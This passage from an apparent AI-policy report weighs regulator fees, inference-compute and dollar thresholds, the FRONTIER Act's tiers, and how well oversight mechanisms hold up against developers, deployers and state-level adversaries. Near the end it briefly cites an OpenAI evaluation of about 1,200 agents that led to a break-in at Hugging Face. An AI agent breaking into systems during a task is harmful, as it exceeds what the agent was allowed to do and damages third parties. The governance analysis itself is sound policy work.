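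The NRC's combination of fees looks better than any single fee base. If each of the ten evaluations costs $2 million, the regulator could bill the companies $20 million for evaluations and split the other $80 million in proportion to revenue. The chatbot company would then pay $80 million and the agent company $20 million. These service fees would supply 20% of the total, close to the NRC's 23%, so a company would save relatively little by avoiding an evaluation.

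### Paying before release

Yearly fees stop when a developer goes bankrupt, but someone may still need to protect the stored weights from theft, respond to incidents, and keep a hosted model safe while customers move to another. Before release, a developer could put money for this work into a trust that its creditors could not reach. If the work cost $5 million a year for five years, the trust would need about $23.6 million when the developer failed, assuming growth of 2% a year above inflation. The developer could get the money back after transferring the weights to a secure custodian or deleting them, though a regulator would find it hard to confirm that no copies remained.

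Small developers would have the most trouble paying. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $23.6 million is about 0.2% of that revenue, but a startup might not earn that much in total. A bond would spread the startup's cost, to about $470,000 a year at a 2% premium. But sureties charge risky companies more and may refuse them altogether, so the developers most likely to fail would have the most trouble getting a bond.

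Governments can also waive or reduce fees for small companies and pay the difference themselves. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first drug application, and for 2026 the NRC does not recover $10.4 million from small licence holders. Such exemptions are reasonable for models that pose little danger. A small company with a dangerous model needs as much supervision as a large company would, so an exemption should lower its fees without reducing the checks.

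Open-weight models are harder to fit into any such scheme because the need for oversight has no end date. Paying $5 million a year forever would take a fund of $250 million earning 2% a year. The money could pay for testing how people misuse the model, warning likely victims and building defences, but it could not recall copies of the model. Few developers who give their models away could afford such a fund, and an American or European regulator may have no way to collect the money from a developer in China.

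The regulator could instead charge the companies that host open-weight models and sell access to them, since these companies earn money from the models and have customers the regulator can count. People who run private copies would pay nothing, so taxes or a levy on the large developers would have to cover the cost of monitoring them for misuse. For hosted models, a yearly fee would probably cover most of the cost of oversight, with a smaller bond to cover the period after a developer fails.

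## Thresholds that count inference compute

Inference compute could help determine which models a law covers, as well as a company's share of a regulator's bill. Several researchers want to count it alongside training compute because extra inference can make a model more capable. They disagree about what to count. Options include the compute spent on one task, a model's ability to make use of long reasoning, the largest compute budget a customer can buy, and the total compute used for all customers.

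### A weighted sum

Adding one task's inference directly to the training compute would barely change the total. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues add the logarithms of the two figures instead:

C = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

With base-ten logarithms, each tenfold increase in training compute adds *a* to the score, and each tenfold increase in inference compute adds *b*. They call the measure "straightforward, albeit imperfect" and give no values for *a* and *b*.

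Ord's rule of thumb suggests a = 1 and b = 0.7. The table applies those weights to two invented models. Model A took 10^26 FLOP to train, which is the American threshold, and model B took 10^24. If each has 100 billion active parameters, 10^14 FLOP produce an answer of about 500 tokens, and 10^18 produce about 5 million tokens.

| Inference per task | Score of model A | Score of model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
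| 10^14 FLOP | 26 + 9.8 = 35.8 | 24 + 9.8 = 33.8 |
| 10^16 FLOP | 26 + 11.2 = 37.2 | 24 + 11.2 = 35.2 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 26 + 12.6 = 38.6 | 24 + 12.6 = 36.6 |

Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 35.8, so that model A just meets it when giving ordinary answers. Model B falls below the threshold in ordinary chat but crosses it when it uses about 7 × 10^16 operations per task, or 360,000 tokens.

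That crossing point depends heavily on b. Model B has to make up for two orders of magnitude less training compute, which takes 2/b orders of magnitude more inference compute. The research Ord cites is consistent with any b from 0.5 to 1. If the legislature sets the line at model A's ordinary score regardless of b, model B crosses it at 5 million tokens when b is 0.5 and at 50,000 when b is 1.

Better data might not be enough to determine the weight, because the right value depends on the unit of measurement and the task. Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate between inference and training gives a b of about 0.7 in tokens but around 1 in FLOP.

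The formula's value also keeps rising as inference compute increases. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the European threshold, would reach 35.8 by spending about 5 × 10^19 operations on a task, which one A100 chip can do in two days. Real models stop improving long before they could close a gap that large, so the formula would cover many models that pose no unusual danger.

Using aggregate inference in the formula would not help either. Serving ten times as many customers would add 0.7 to the score, as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, without making the model more capable.

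### Ord's two-tier line

Ord has suggested a simpler change. A law could cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, if their post-training enables them to use large amounts of inference compute. Ord thinks OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3, may outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP despite technically falling below that threshold.

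The lower line would bring in DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but leave out the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which also reasons at length.

When Ord first proposed a lower threshold for reasoning models in February 2025, such models were still new. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the lower threshold would work much like a general threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues already think 10^25 covers too many models, and a regulator that had to examine every reasoning model above 10^24 would have far more work.

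The second condition is also hard to define. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that the extra training for long reasoning can take very little data and compute, and a downstream company may do it after the original developer has released the model. A regulator could instead test whether a model can reason at length. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines a scaling curve, G(B), as a system's score with a budget of B for each problem, averaged over the problems and the randomness in its answers. A law could apply the lower threshold to any model whose score rises by, say, ten points between 10,000 and a million tokens. But then someone would have to test every model above 10^24 to find out whether the law covered it, and a compute threshold is attractive mainly because it avoids that expense.

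Ord acknowledges that two tiers would add complexity and make the threshold less clear. Still, the proposal has one advantage over the weighted sum, since a model's training history stays the same however customers use the model.

### Objects and uses

That advantage matters because of an objection that Ord raised in the February 2025 paper. Training thresholds try to separate systems that could be dangerous from those that could not. They regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Once inference enters the threshold, a model's status depends on how someone is using it, which Ord considers a different and more challenging kind of rule. (The October version drops this argument but keeps the worry about complexity.)

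Model B would be above the threshold on the day a customer gave it 400,000 tokens for a task and below it the next day, even though its weights had not changed. The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission would then depend on a customer's request.

Caparelli Piochi replies that under long reasoning a model's capability depends on both its weights and its inference settings, so a rule based only on the trained model leaves out the deployed system. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues likewise warn that policymakers who ignore inference risk underestimating a model's real-world impact. Both points seem right, but they are reasons for a regulator to know about inference, and it can get that information from companies the law already covers.

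A better answer to Ord is to count the largest inference budget a developer offers, rather than what each customer uses. The developer sets that maximum and knows it before release. A developer that lowered the maximum to stay below the threshold would also limit what its customers could do, so the law would still have some effect. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone who runs a copy can choose the budget.

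### Inference by customers and inference in training

Erben and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Ord's for a different reason. They argue that people downstream of the developer will use techniques such as long reasoning and repeated attempts, so a threshold aimed at developers would not cover this inference. They allow that a combined measure could still be useful in some contexts.

"Downstream" is a fair description of a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but it fits hosted models less well. OpenAI runs the inference for ChatGPT itself and decides how long the model may reason, so it could reasonably have duties concerning that inference even if the threshold doesn't count it.

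Erben and colleagues make an exception for inference done during training, which they would count as training compute. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing 29 million games against itself, and generating those games required inference. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning run for a 32-billion-parameter language model that used about four times as much compute for inference as for training, so a count that excluded inference would have missed about 80% of the run's compute.

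Ord's objection does not apply to this exception, because the inference helps to determine the weights and is over before anyone uses the model. The difficulty is deciding how much of that inference to count. Suppose a developer has a model with 100 billion active parameters generate 50 trillion tokens of practice material, then keeps the best 5 trillion for training. Generating the kept tokens takes 10^24 FLOP, but generating all of them takes 10^25, which equals the European threshold. Erben and colleagues list discarded samples among the complications of counting synthetic data. Counting everything seems better, since the developer could not have selected the best samples without producing the others.

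### Declared budgets and tests at the ceiling

Caparelli Piochi would leave the threshold alone and add three duties. Developers would:

- declare the maximum reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model, backed by signed technical specifications and logs fit for an audit
- run their tests for dangerous capabilities at that maximum
- keep full reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) for high-risk applications, and show them to auditors on request

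Caparelli Piochi argues that regulators could write all three into technical annexes to the EU's code of practice without waiting for a research breakthrough. This looks right for the first two. According to Ord, the code already requires developers to account for inference compute, so a declared maximum would mainly make that requirement precise. Reasoning traces are less certain to be useful because, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges, the text may not reflect what determined the answer.

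The maximum should cover a whole task, not just one call, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per call, 500 calls could use 50 million tokens, and a test at 100,000 tokens would be a poor measure of what the agent could do. A company that lets customers run teams of agents would also have to declare a limit for the team.

Tests at the ceiling are affordable for most tasks. At the price AISI paid for its hacking tests, a run of a billion tokens would cost $200, and a thousand such runs would cost $200,000. Developers should also test at several smaller budgets. If the scaling curve is flat at the ceiling, a higher ceiling probably adds little danger. If the curve is still rising, the regulator knows the result will soon be out of date.

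Open-weight developers have no ceiling to declare. Caparelli Piochi proposes that they disclose the relevant information in the model's documentation instead. They could also publish the scaling curve up to the largest budget they can afford, so that others would at least have some warning of what the model can do with more computation.

### Reports and caps on total inference

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considers counting all the compute used in a model's development and deployment. Cloud companies would watch for inference that exceeded the model's training compute by some margin and report it to the regulator, unless the regulator had authorised the work or trusted the customer. The regulator could then investigate what the compute was for.

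Such a threshold would mostly apply to popular products. A heavily used model could reach it within months, while OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem probably used far less compute than the threshold. Because the threshold rises with training compute, it would be lowest for the weakest models. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP would reach it after running for about a year on a single A100.

The exemption for trusted customers would exclude many popular products, leaving unfamiliar customers who buy large amounts of inference. A fixed reporting threshold for each customer would identify these buyers more directly. Caputo admits that any such system would be more intrusive than monitoring for large training runs, and that it might fail if dangerous uses do not need unusual amounts of compute.

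A cap on a model's total inference compute would be technically easy for hosted models, because providers already limit each customer's use. Anthropic, for example, allows customers on its lowest tier 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. But a cap would block harmless uses such as translation along with harmful ones such as cyberattacks, and it would loosen whenever engineers found a way to get more answers from the same compute. It makes more sense as an emergency power to slow a model's use while the developer fixes a specific danger that a regulator has found.

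### What providers can measure

All these rules require someone to count inference compute. Companies that sell access to models already count tokens, because they charge by the token. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four record input and output tokens for each request, with separate figures for reasoning tokens and for text stored from earlier requests. To convert tokens into FLOP, a regulator would also need the model's number of active parameters, which the developer knows but may not publish.

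A cloud company that only rents out chips has less information. Erben and colleagues explain that it knows how many chips a customer has, how they are connected and how long the customer uses them. It can use this to estimate the most computation the customer could have done, but chips that serve users could have done far less. The cloud company may also belong to the developer, which would make it a poor source of independent evidence. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where EU regulators would need help from other governments.

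Training is easier to detect than inference because its chips have to exchange updates constantly, so developers usually put tens of thousands of them on one fast network. Inference requests from different users rarely depend on one another, so a company can serve a model from many smaller sites, each with only enough chips to hold a copy. Ord expects this dispersal to make customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls less effective. When people run a small model on their own machines, there may be no one counting the compute.

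Governments could instead count computing capacity. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 320,000 A100s, whether they used them for training or for serving. The rule applied to the data centre itself, so no one had to look at customers' requests. But it missed smaller sites and did not show which models the clusters ran.

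The effect on privacy depends on what the logs contain. A monthly total for each model reveals almost nothing about any user. Totals for each customer reveal something about a business, and the text of requests and reasoning may include medical histories, legal advice or trade secrets. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on query monitoring is underdeveloped.

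Duties to log text would also conflict with providers' current retention promises. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt for no retention. A regulator that wanted reasoning traces would have to override some of those agreements, so it makes sense to limit the duty to high-risk uses, as Caparelli Piochi does. Providers could report declared budgets and total token counts without keeping any text.

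### Ansari's 20 mechanisms

Ansari also asked how ready the tools for governing inference are. The paper lists 20 mechanisms in three groups. Monitoring mechanisms record what a model is doing, verification mechanisms give evidence that the records are true, and enforcement mechanisms restrict what the model or its users can do. Ansari rated each one for readiness from academic papers and the four companies' documentation:

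| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial foundation already in use | 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| Two to three years away | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Needs five to ten years of research | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Speculative | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top rating means that at least one major provider sells or uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. Token counts, for example, get the top rating, but methods for proving to an outsider which computation produced a given answer still need research.

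Ansari then rated every mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles (developer, deployer, user, and someone who fine-tunes the model). A deployer is whoever runs the model for others. These are the numbers of mechanisms, out of 20, that Ansari judged adequate against users and deployers:

| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
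| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (a state) | 3 | 0 |

Ansari rated 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective against a state-level deployer. Nearly all the mechanisms depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, so an international agreement on inference could not rely on them alone. A national law is more likely to work because it can back companies' reports with audits, penalties and whistleblower protection, though the ratings for deployers are a reason not to simply trust a company's figures.

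The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked readiness for seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step stricter on the other two. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74, which gives partial credit for near misses. The unweighted kappa is 0.53. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ansari accepts that seven ratings are too few for a precise figure, and the check did not cover the 240 ratings against adversaries. The broad pattern is believable, since tools that companies built to control their customers should work best on customers, but the exact counts could easily change with another rater.

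### Triggers and duties

A threshold has to classify each model unambiguously, early enough for the duties to matter, using facts that the developer has and a regulator can check. Inference compute used during training meets that standard and belongs in the training count. Ord's two-tier threshold nearly meets it. The lower tier would cover many harmless models, so it should carry only light duties, such as notifying the regulator and reporting test results at large inference budgets.

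The weighted sum differs from task to task, so it doesn't work as a regulatory trigger, but a regulator could use it to decide which models to test first. Total inference compute doesn't work as a trigger either, because it mainly measures a model's popularity. Reporting it is still useful for models that a law already covers, since a sudden rise in use may justify reviewing their safeguards again.

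Declaring inference budgets and testing at several of them work best as duties for models the law already covers, rather than as triggers for coverage. Another test can correct an error in a declared budget, whereas an error in a trigger could leave a dangerous model outside the law altogether. These duties would still miss a model below the training threshold that becomes dangerous with long reasoning. The European Commission can already designate such a model based on its capabilities, but California's SB 53 has no equivalent, so California would need a new law.

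For covered models, the duty to test should continue after release. A developer that raised its limit from 5 million to 50 million tokens per job should have to test again, because by Ord's rule the change could be equivalent to up to a fivefold increase in training compute.

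## Thresholds set in money

A law can also set its threshold in dollars. Four different amounts could serve, and each would pick out different models or companies:

| Amount | What it counts | When the developer knows it | Use in law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training cost | The computation, and perhaps the staff, behind one model | Roughly, before training | Vetoed California bill SB 1047; first version of New York's RAISE Act |
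| Revenue | Everything the company sells in a year | After the year ends | California's SB 53 |
| Research and development (R&D) spending | All the company's work on building AI | When it sets its budget | Proposed in the federal FRONTIER Act |
| Lifetime operating cost | Running and overseeing one model from release to retirement | After retirement | None known |

Thresholds on training cost or lifetime operating cost apply to a single model, while thresholds on revenue or R&D spending are entity-based triggers, which apply to the developer rather than to each model it builds.

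### The cost of training one model

SB 1047 originally set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, one version also covered models below that threshold if their developers expected them to match the capabilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The bill would then have still covered equally capable models that needed less compute because of better algorithms.

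Critics worried that computation would get cheaper until the bill covered far more than the leading models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The legislature therefore also required that the training compute cost at least $100 million.

New York's RAISE Act had the same floor until March 2026. Because the floor was an extra condition, removing it widened the law. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations now counts as a frontier model in New York even if the training cost only $40 million.

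Erben and colleagues argue that cost and compute thresholds measure the same thing, since the cost is the price of the operations. They put 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million. At that price, 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, and $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. They also cite an estimate that computation gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so two years later $100 million would buy about 2.6 × 10^26. A fixed dollar threshold therefore allows more operations each year, but that number takes nearly eight years to grow tenfold, while the largest training runs grow that much in about a year and a half.

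Cost is also harder to measure. Erben and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether to include staff and experiments. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a model with a $30 million final run might count as costing $30 million or $300 million, depending on what is included. The price of computation is also uncertain. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, a single run could cost anywhere from $60 million to $120 million.

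SB 1047 would have priced training compute at average cloud prices at the start of training. But a law that multiplies operations by a standard price is effectively a compute threshold converted to dollars. Erben and colleagues call a cost threshold feasible and worth considering, but see "little upside" in it. That seems right, though legislators may find dollars easier to debate than FLOP.

### Company revenue

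SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier amendment to the bill set the threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, had two revenue thresholds. According to the essay *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a developer needed $50 million in revenue the previous year to be covered and $500 million to face the heavier duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws have no revenue condition for ordinary frontier developers. The $50 million threshold probably mattered little in mid-2026, because practically every developer, according to the essay, was either above $500 million or not covered at all.

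Revenue is the easiest of the four amounts to check, but a laboratory funded by investors can train a leading model and use it for research before it has sold anything. Revenue also depends on a company's business model. A developer that gives away its model's weights may earn little even if millions of people use the model.

### Spending on research and development

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on a company's spending. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the law would cover a company before that spending has produced a model. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say a law could count only spending on compute.

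Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI's o1 gained much of its ability in ways that a compute threshold measures badly, but OpenAI remained one of the few companies spending enough to lead the field. Legislators can track those companies more easily than they can track the methods the companies use.

If the trigger is based on models, the law must also define when an updated model becomes a new one. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and give them new tools. A law that covers the company can instead require it to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found, and to report major decisions in between.

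Some dangers come from a developer's training methods or from a combination of models, rather than from any one model. A foreign government might steal a developer's training method and use it to build powerful models. Or a developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Each could look acceptable when tested alone, but the two together might not.

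Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are approved one by one, since a maker usually can't make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory. The comparison with banks works well for hosted models, whose developers can change the safeguards, tools and weights at any time. An open-weight model is more like a drug, because its developer has little control over it after release.

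The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act adopts part of this approach. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), first requires that a developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It then uses money to decide how much the developer must do. The amounts cover the previous 36 months and include the company's affiliates, and the duties are as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes them:

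| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Duties added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
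| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessment |

Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. OpenAI would be in the top tier based on figures for 2024 and 2025, when it spent about $27 billion on R&D and took in about $6 billion during GPT-5's four months alone.

Under the revenue condition, a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to have a safety framework or an audit. Yet it could do everything its rivals do internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause has no revenue condition and would cover such a laboratory.

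### Splitting, relabelling and small developers

A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking. They add that so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier that such an attempt would be obvious.

Careful drafting can also make a spending threshold harder to avoid. A draft statute by Ball counts companies together if one owns at least 25% of the voting interests in the other, and uses standard American accounting rules to define spending. The FRONTIER Act counts money paid or owed for AI development whether the company records it as an expense at once or spreads it over several years, so a developer could not get under the threshold through its choice of accounting method. The bill's definition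 of an affiliate is less carefully drafted. Read literally, it covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which could leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A court might well read it more broadly, but adding one word would remove the ambiguity.

A spending trigger can also discourage spending on safety. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI development spending includes security and evaluation. If a developer has spent $970 million over three years, a new $40 million testing programme would take it over $1 billion and make it subject to the framework and audit requirements. The effect is limited to companies near a threshold, because one that has already spent $3 billion would still be over $1 billion if it cut its tests.

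Excluding all safety spending would remove this incentive but give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work. They could do this for much of their research, because the same reinforcement learning can make a model both more obedient and more useful. A better rule would exclude only costs that an auditor can easily identify, such as payments to outside evaluators and the cost of protecting weights from theft.

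The harder objection concerns developers that spend little. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and that supervising only the largest companies would then not be enough. They argue that those companies would still need special attention because new dangers would appear there first, but admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with AI, and warn that strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty.

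A compute threshold would miss many of the same models, so this objection does not favour one. LawAI, a legal research group, considers compute an excellent initial filter but recommends pairing it with exemptions, tiers and capability tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept combining compute and company size as a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act uses compute to determine coverage and spending to determine the weight of the duties, which seems better than using either alone. The Act would be better still without the revenue condition.

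### When the same ability gets cheaper

Any threshold set in dollars needs to account for falling prices. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Their estimate is based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the cost falls about 13-fold each year, to 8% of what it was (0.53^4).

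*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of five- to tenfold a year. At these three rates, work that costs $100 million today would later cost:

| Years later | Falling 5-fold a year | Falling 10-fold a year | Falling 13-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $20 million | $10 million | $7.7 million |
| 2 | $4 million | $1 million | $0.6 million |
| 3 | $0.8 million | $0.1 million | $46,000 |

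At Epoch's rate, a company subject to a threshold of $100 million in operating cost could, after two years, do almost 169 times as much of the same work before the law applied.

These are the costs of using models, so they bear most directly on a threshold in operating cost. Training also gets cheaper, but how much cheaper is less certain. One estimate is that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. By that estimate, and with computation getting 1.35 times cheaper a year, a $100 million training run could be matched for about $8.6 million two years later. The essay *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls much faster, between about 16-fold and 60-fold a year. Even at 16-fold, the matching run would cost only about $210,000 after two years.

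A legislature could index the threshold by lowering it each year at the rate prices fall, but no single rate fits. An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test, MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on another, AIME 2024. After two years, an index based on MATH 500 would cut a $100 million threshold to about $170,000, while one based on AIME would cut it to $9.6 million.

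Even a perfect index would soon stop being useful. If the threshold fell 13-fold a year, it would be $46,000 after three years, and many ordinary businesses would spend that much on running a model. If the ability in question were dangerous, it would be right for the law to cover all of them, but no regulator could review each one.

Existing indexing rules mostly raise thresholds over time. The TIER Act, a banking bill published on Bill Sponsor, would raise a threshold for banks from $250 billion to $370 billion, then adjust it every five years in line with economic growth. That makes sense for a rule about large banks, since a bank of a given size matters less in a bigger economy.

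The same reason for raising thresholds applies to AI laws aimed at the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If smaller companies' spending grows similarly, a fixed threshold of $1 billion will eventually cover many that are far behind the leaders. Falling prices are less of a problem for a spending threshold, because leading companies have used cheaper computation to do more research instead of cutting their budgets.

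The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would review the thresholds at least every two years and would have to aim for the level that best covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and inflation. If better algorithms let companies with $200 million budgets build dangerous models, the official could publish that finding, but lowering the thresholds would require a new law. A power to lower them, with the same 180 days' notice that the bill gives for increases, would fix this.

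### A trigger based on lifetime operating cost

No known law, bill or published proposal uses lifetime operating cost to decide which models to regulate. The simplest rule would cover a model once its total running cost reached a fixed sum, such as $100 million. A model that costs $1 million a day to run would reach that sum in 100 days. A dangerous model that costs only $10,000 a day, perhaps because few laboratories use it, would take about 27 years.

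The Pentagon's cost-growth rules suggest a better design, because they compare a programme with its own early estimate. For AI it could work like this:

1. Before release, the developer files a forecast of the model's use in each month of the coming year, with the largest budget it will allow for one task and the tools the model can operate.
2. The regulator sets the required safeguards to match the forecast, so that a higher forecast brings stricter ones.
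3. The developer reports actual use every month.
4. If use passes three times the forecast, the developer must repeat its safety tests and the regulator reviews the safeguards again. The model stays on sale meanwhile, unless the review finds a specific danger.
5. The developer then files a new forecast. The regulator also keeps the original one, and holds another review if use passes ten times that.

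Suppose a developer forecasts 500 billion tokens a day and its customers use 1.6 trillion. That is 3.2 times the forecast, so a review follows and the developer files a new forecast of 2 trillion. When use later reaches 5.2 trillion, it is 2.6 times the new forecast but more than ten times the original, so there is a second review. If use were compared only with the latest forecast, a developer could grow without limit and avoid review by filing a new forecast just before each review was due.

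The multiple of three is a guess, but a much lower one would cause needless reviews. Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, so a multiple of two might have triggered a review after a single good quarter. The rule would also need a minimum size, because otherwise a research model that went from 10 users to 40 would trigger a review.

Developers would have an incentive to forecast too high, as weapons officials do when they start with a generous estimate. The second step is meant to prevent this by making a high forecast expensive. A developer close to its limit might also slow the growth of its service for a while, which would do little harm and give everyone more time to watch for problems.

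Measuring growth in dollars would undermine this design. With prices falling 13-fold a year, use could grow 13-fold a year without raising the bill or triggering a review. A dollar measure would also penalize developers for adding oversight. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 24% to compute. If a model's running costs were already 2.6 times the forecast, monitoring that added 24% to them would bring the total to 3.2 times the forecast and trigger a review.

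The regulator can avoid both problems by counting the tokens and agent jobs that customers receive but not those that monitors process. Long reasoning is harder to classify because it can make a model both easier to monitor and more capable. The regulator could exclude reasoning tokens and use the declared budget for each task to detect a change in ability.

With these corrections, the rule no longer measures cost and keeps only lifecycle costing's practice of making a forecast early and checking it later. That practice works better as a duty for developers the law already covers than as a trigger for coverage, because a developer outside the law would have filed no forecast to exceed.

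A developer could stay under the threshold by selling nearly identical versions of a model, each with its own forecast, so the regulator should add up the forecasts for all versions built on the same pre-trained weights. If several cloud companies host the model, each could report its share of the use. Nobody can count private copies of an open-weight model, so the rule would work only for models that companies host.

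Requiring developers to file before release makes the rule apply sooner, and requiring them to file before their own staff begin to rely on the model would make it apply sooner still. But some harm happens during tests that cost very little. About 1,200 agents took part in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If each had used 50 million tokens, which cost about $10 at AISI's price, the whole evaluation would have cost about $12,000. It would have fallen below any sensible threshold set in dollars or usage.

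Better design cannot fix this last weakness, which affects all four amounts. A criminal who runs 1,000 hacking attempts at $10 each spends $10,000, which would not show up in a large developer's monthly figures. The criminal also does not need a large developer for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less. Someone who runs such a model at home pays for a computer and electricity, has no revenue or research budget, and files no reports.

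## Capability tests, and how the measures compare

A model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous whether it cost $7 million or $700 million to train. Compute, user numbers and spending are easier to count than that ability, but they only let a regulator guess at it. A regulator could instead give the model the task and see whether it succeeds.

### Benchmarks and combined scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The simplest capability threshold would be a score on one benchmark, but it would soon become outdated. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model can get without cheating is about 93%. A threshold of 80% would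 have separated GPT-4 from its predecessors, but not from anything built since. Companies have also stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a more durable method to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would test each model on several benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and the programming test HumanEval. Principal components analysis would then find the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. The authorities would choose a reference model, and any model that matched or exceeded its combined score would count as having high-impact capabilities.

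Suppose the four weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the reference model scores 70, 60, 50 and 90. Its combined score is 67. A new model with scores of 75, 55, 60 and 85 gets 68 and passes, although it scores lower than the reference model on two of the four tests.

This fits the AI Act well because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Choosing the reference model remains a legal and political decision. The benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's o1 already scored 95% on the hardest level of MATH in 2024, so that test can no longer distinguish between strong models. Hobbhahn and colleagues want a group of experts to choose the benchmarks, which would be updated every six months.

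The Epoch Capabilities Index handles worn-out tests better. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains that it uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who sat different exams. In its usual form, the expected share of tasks a model solves is

share solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the benchmark's difficulty, and a how sharply scores rise with ability. When θ is far above b, every model scores close to 100%. The index then has to rely on harder benchmarks, which it puts on the same scale, and it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests.

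The scores have margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether Gemini 3 Pro reached it. The law would need a rule for such cases, for example one that covers any model whose range reaches the threshold.

### General ability and dangerous ability

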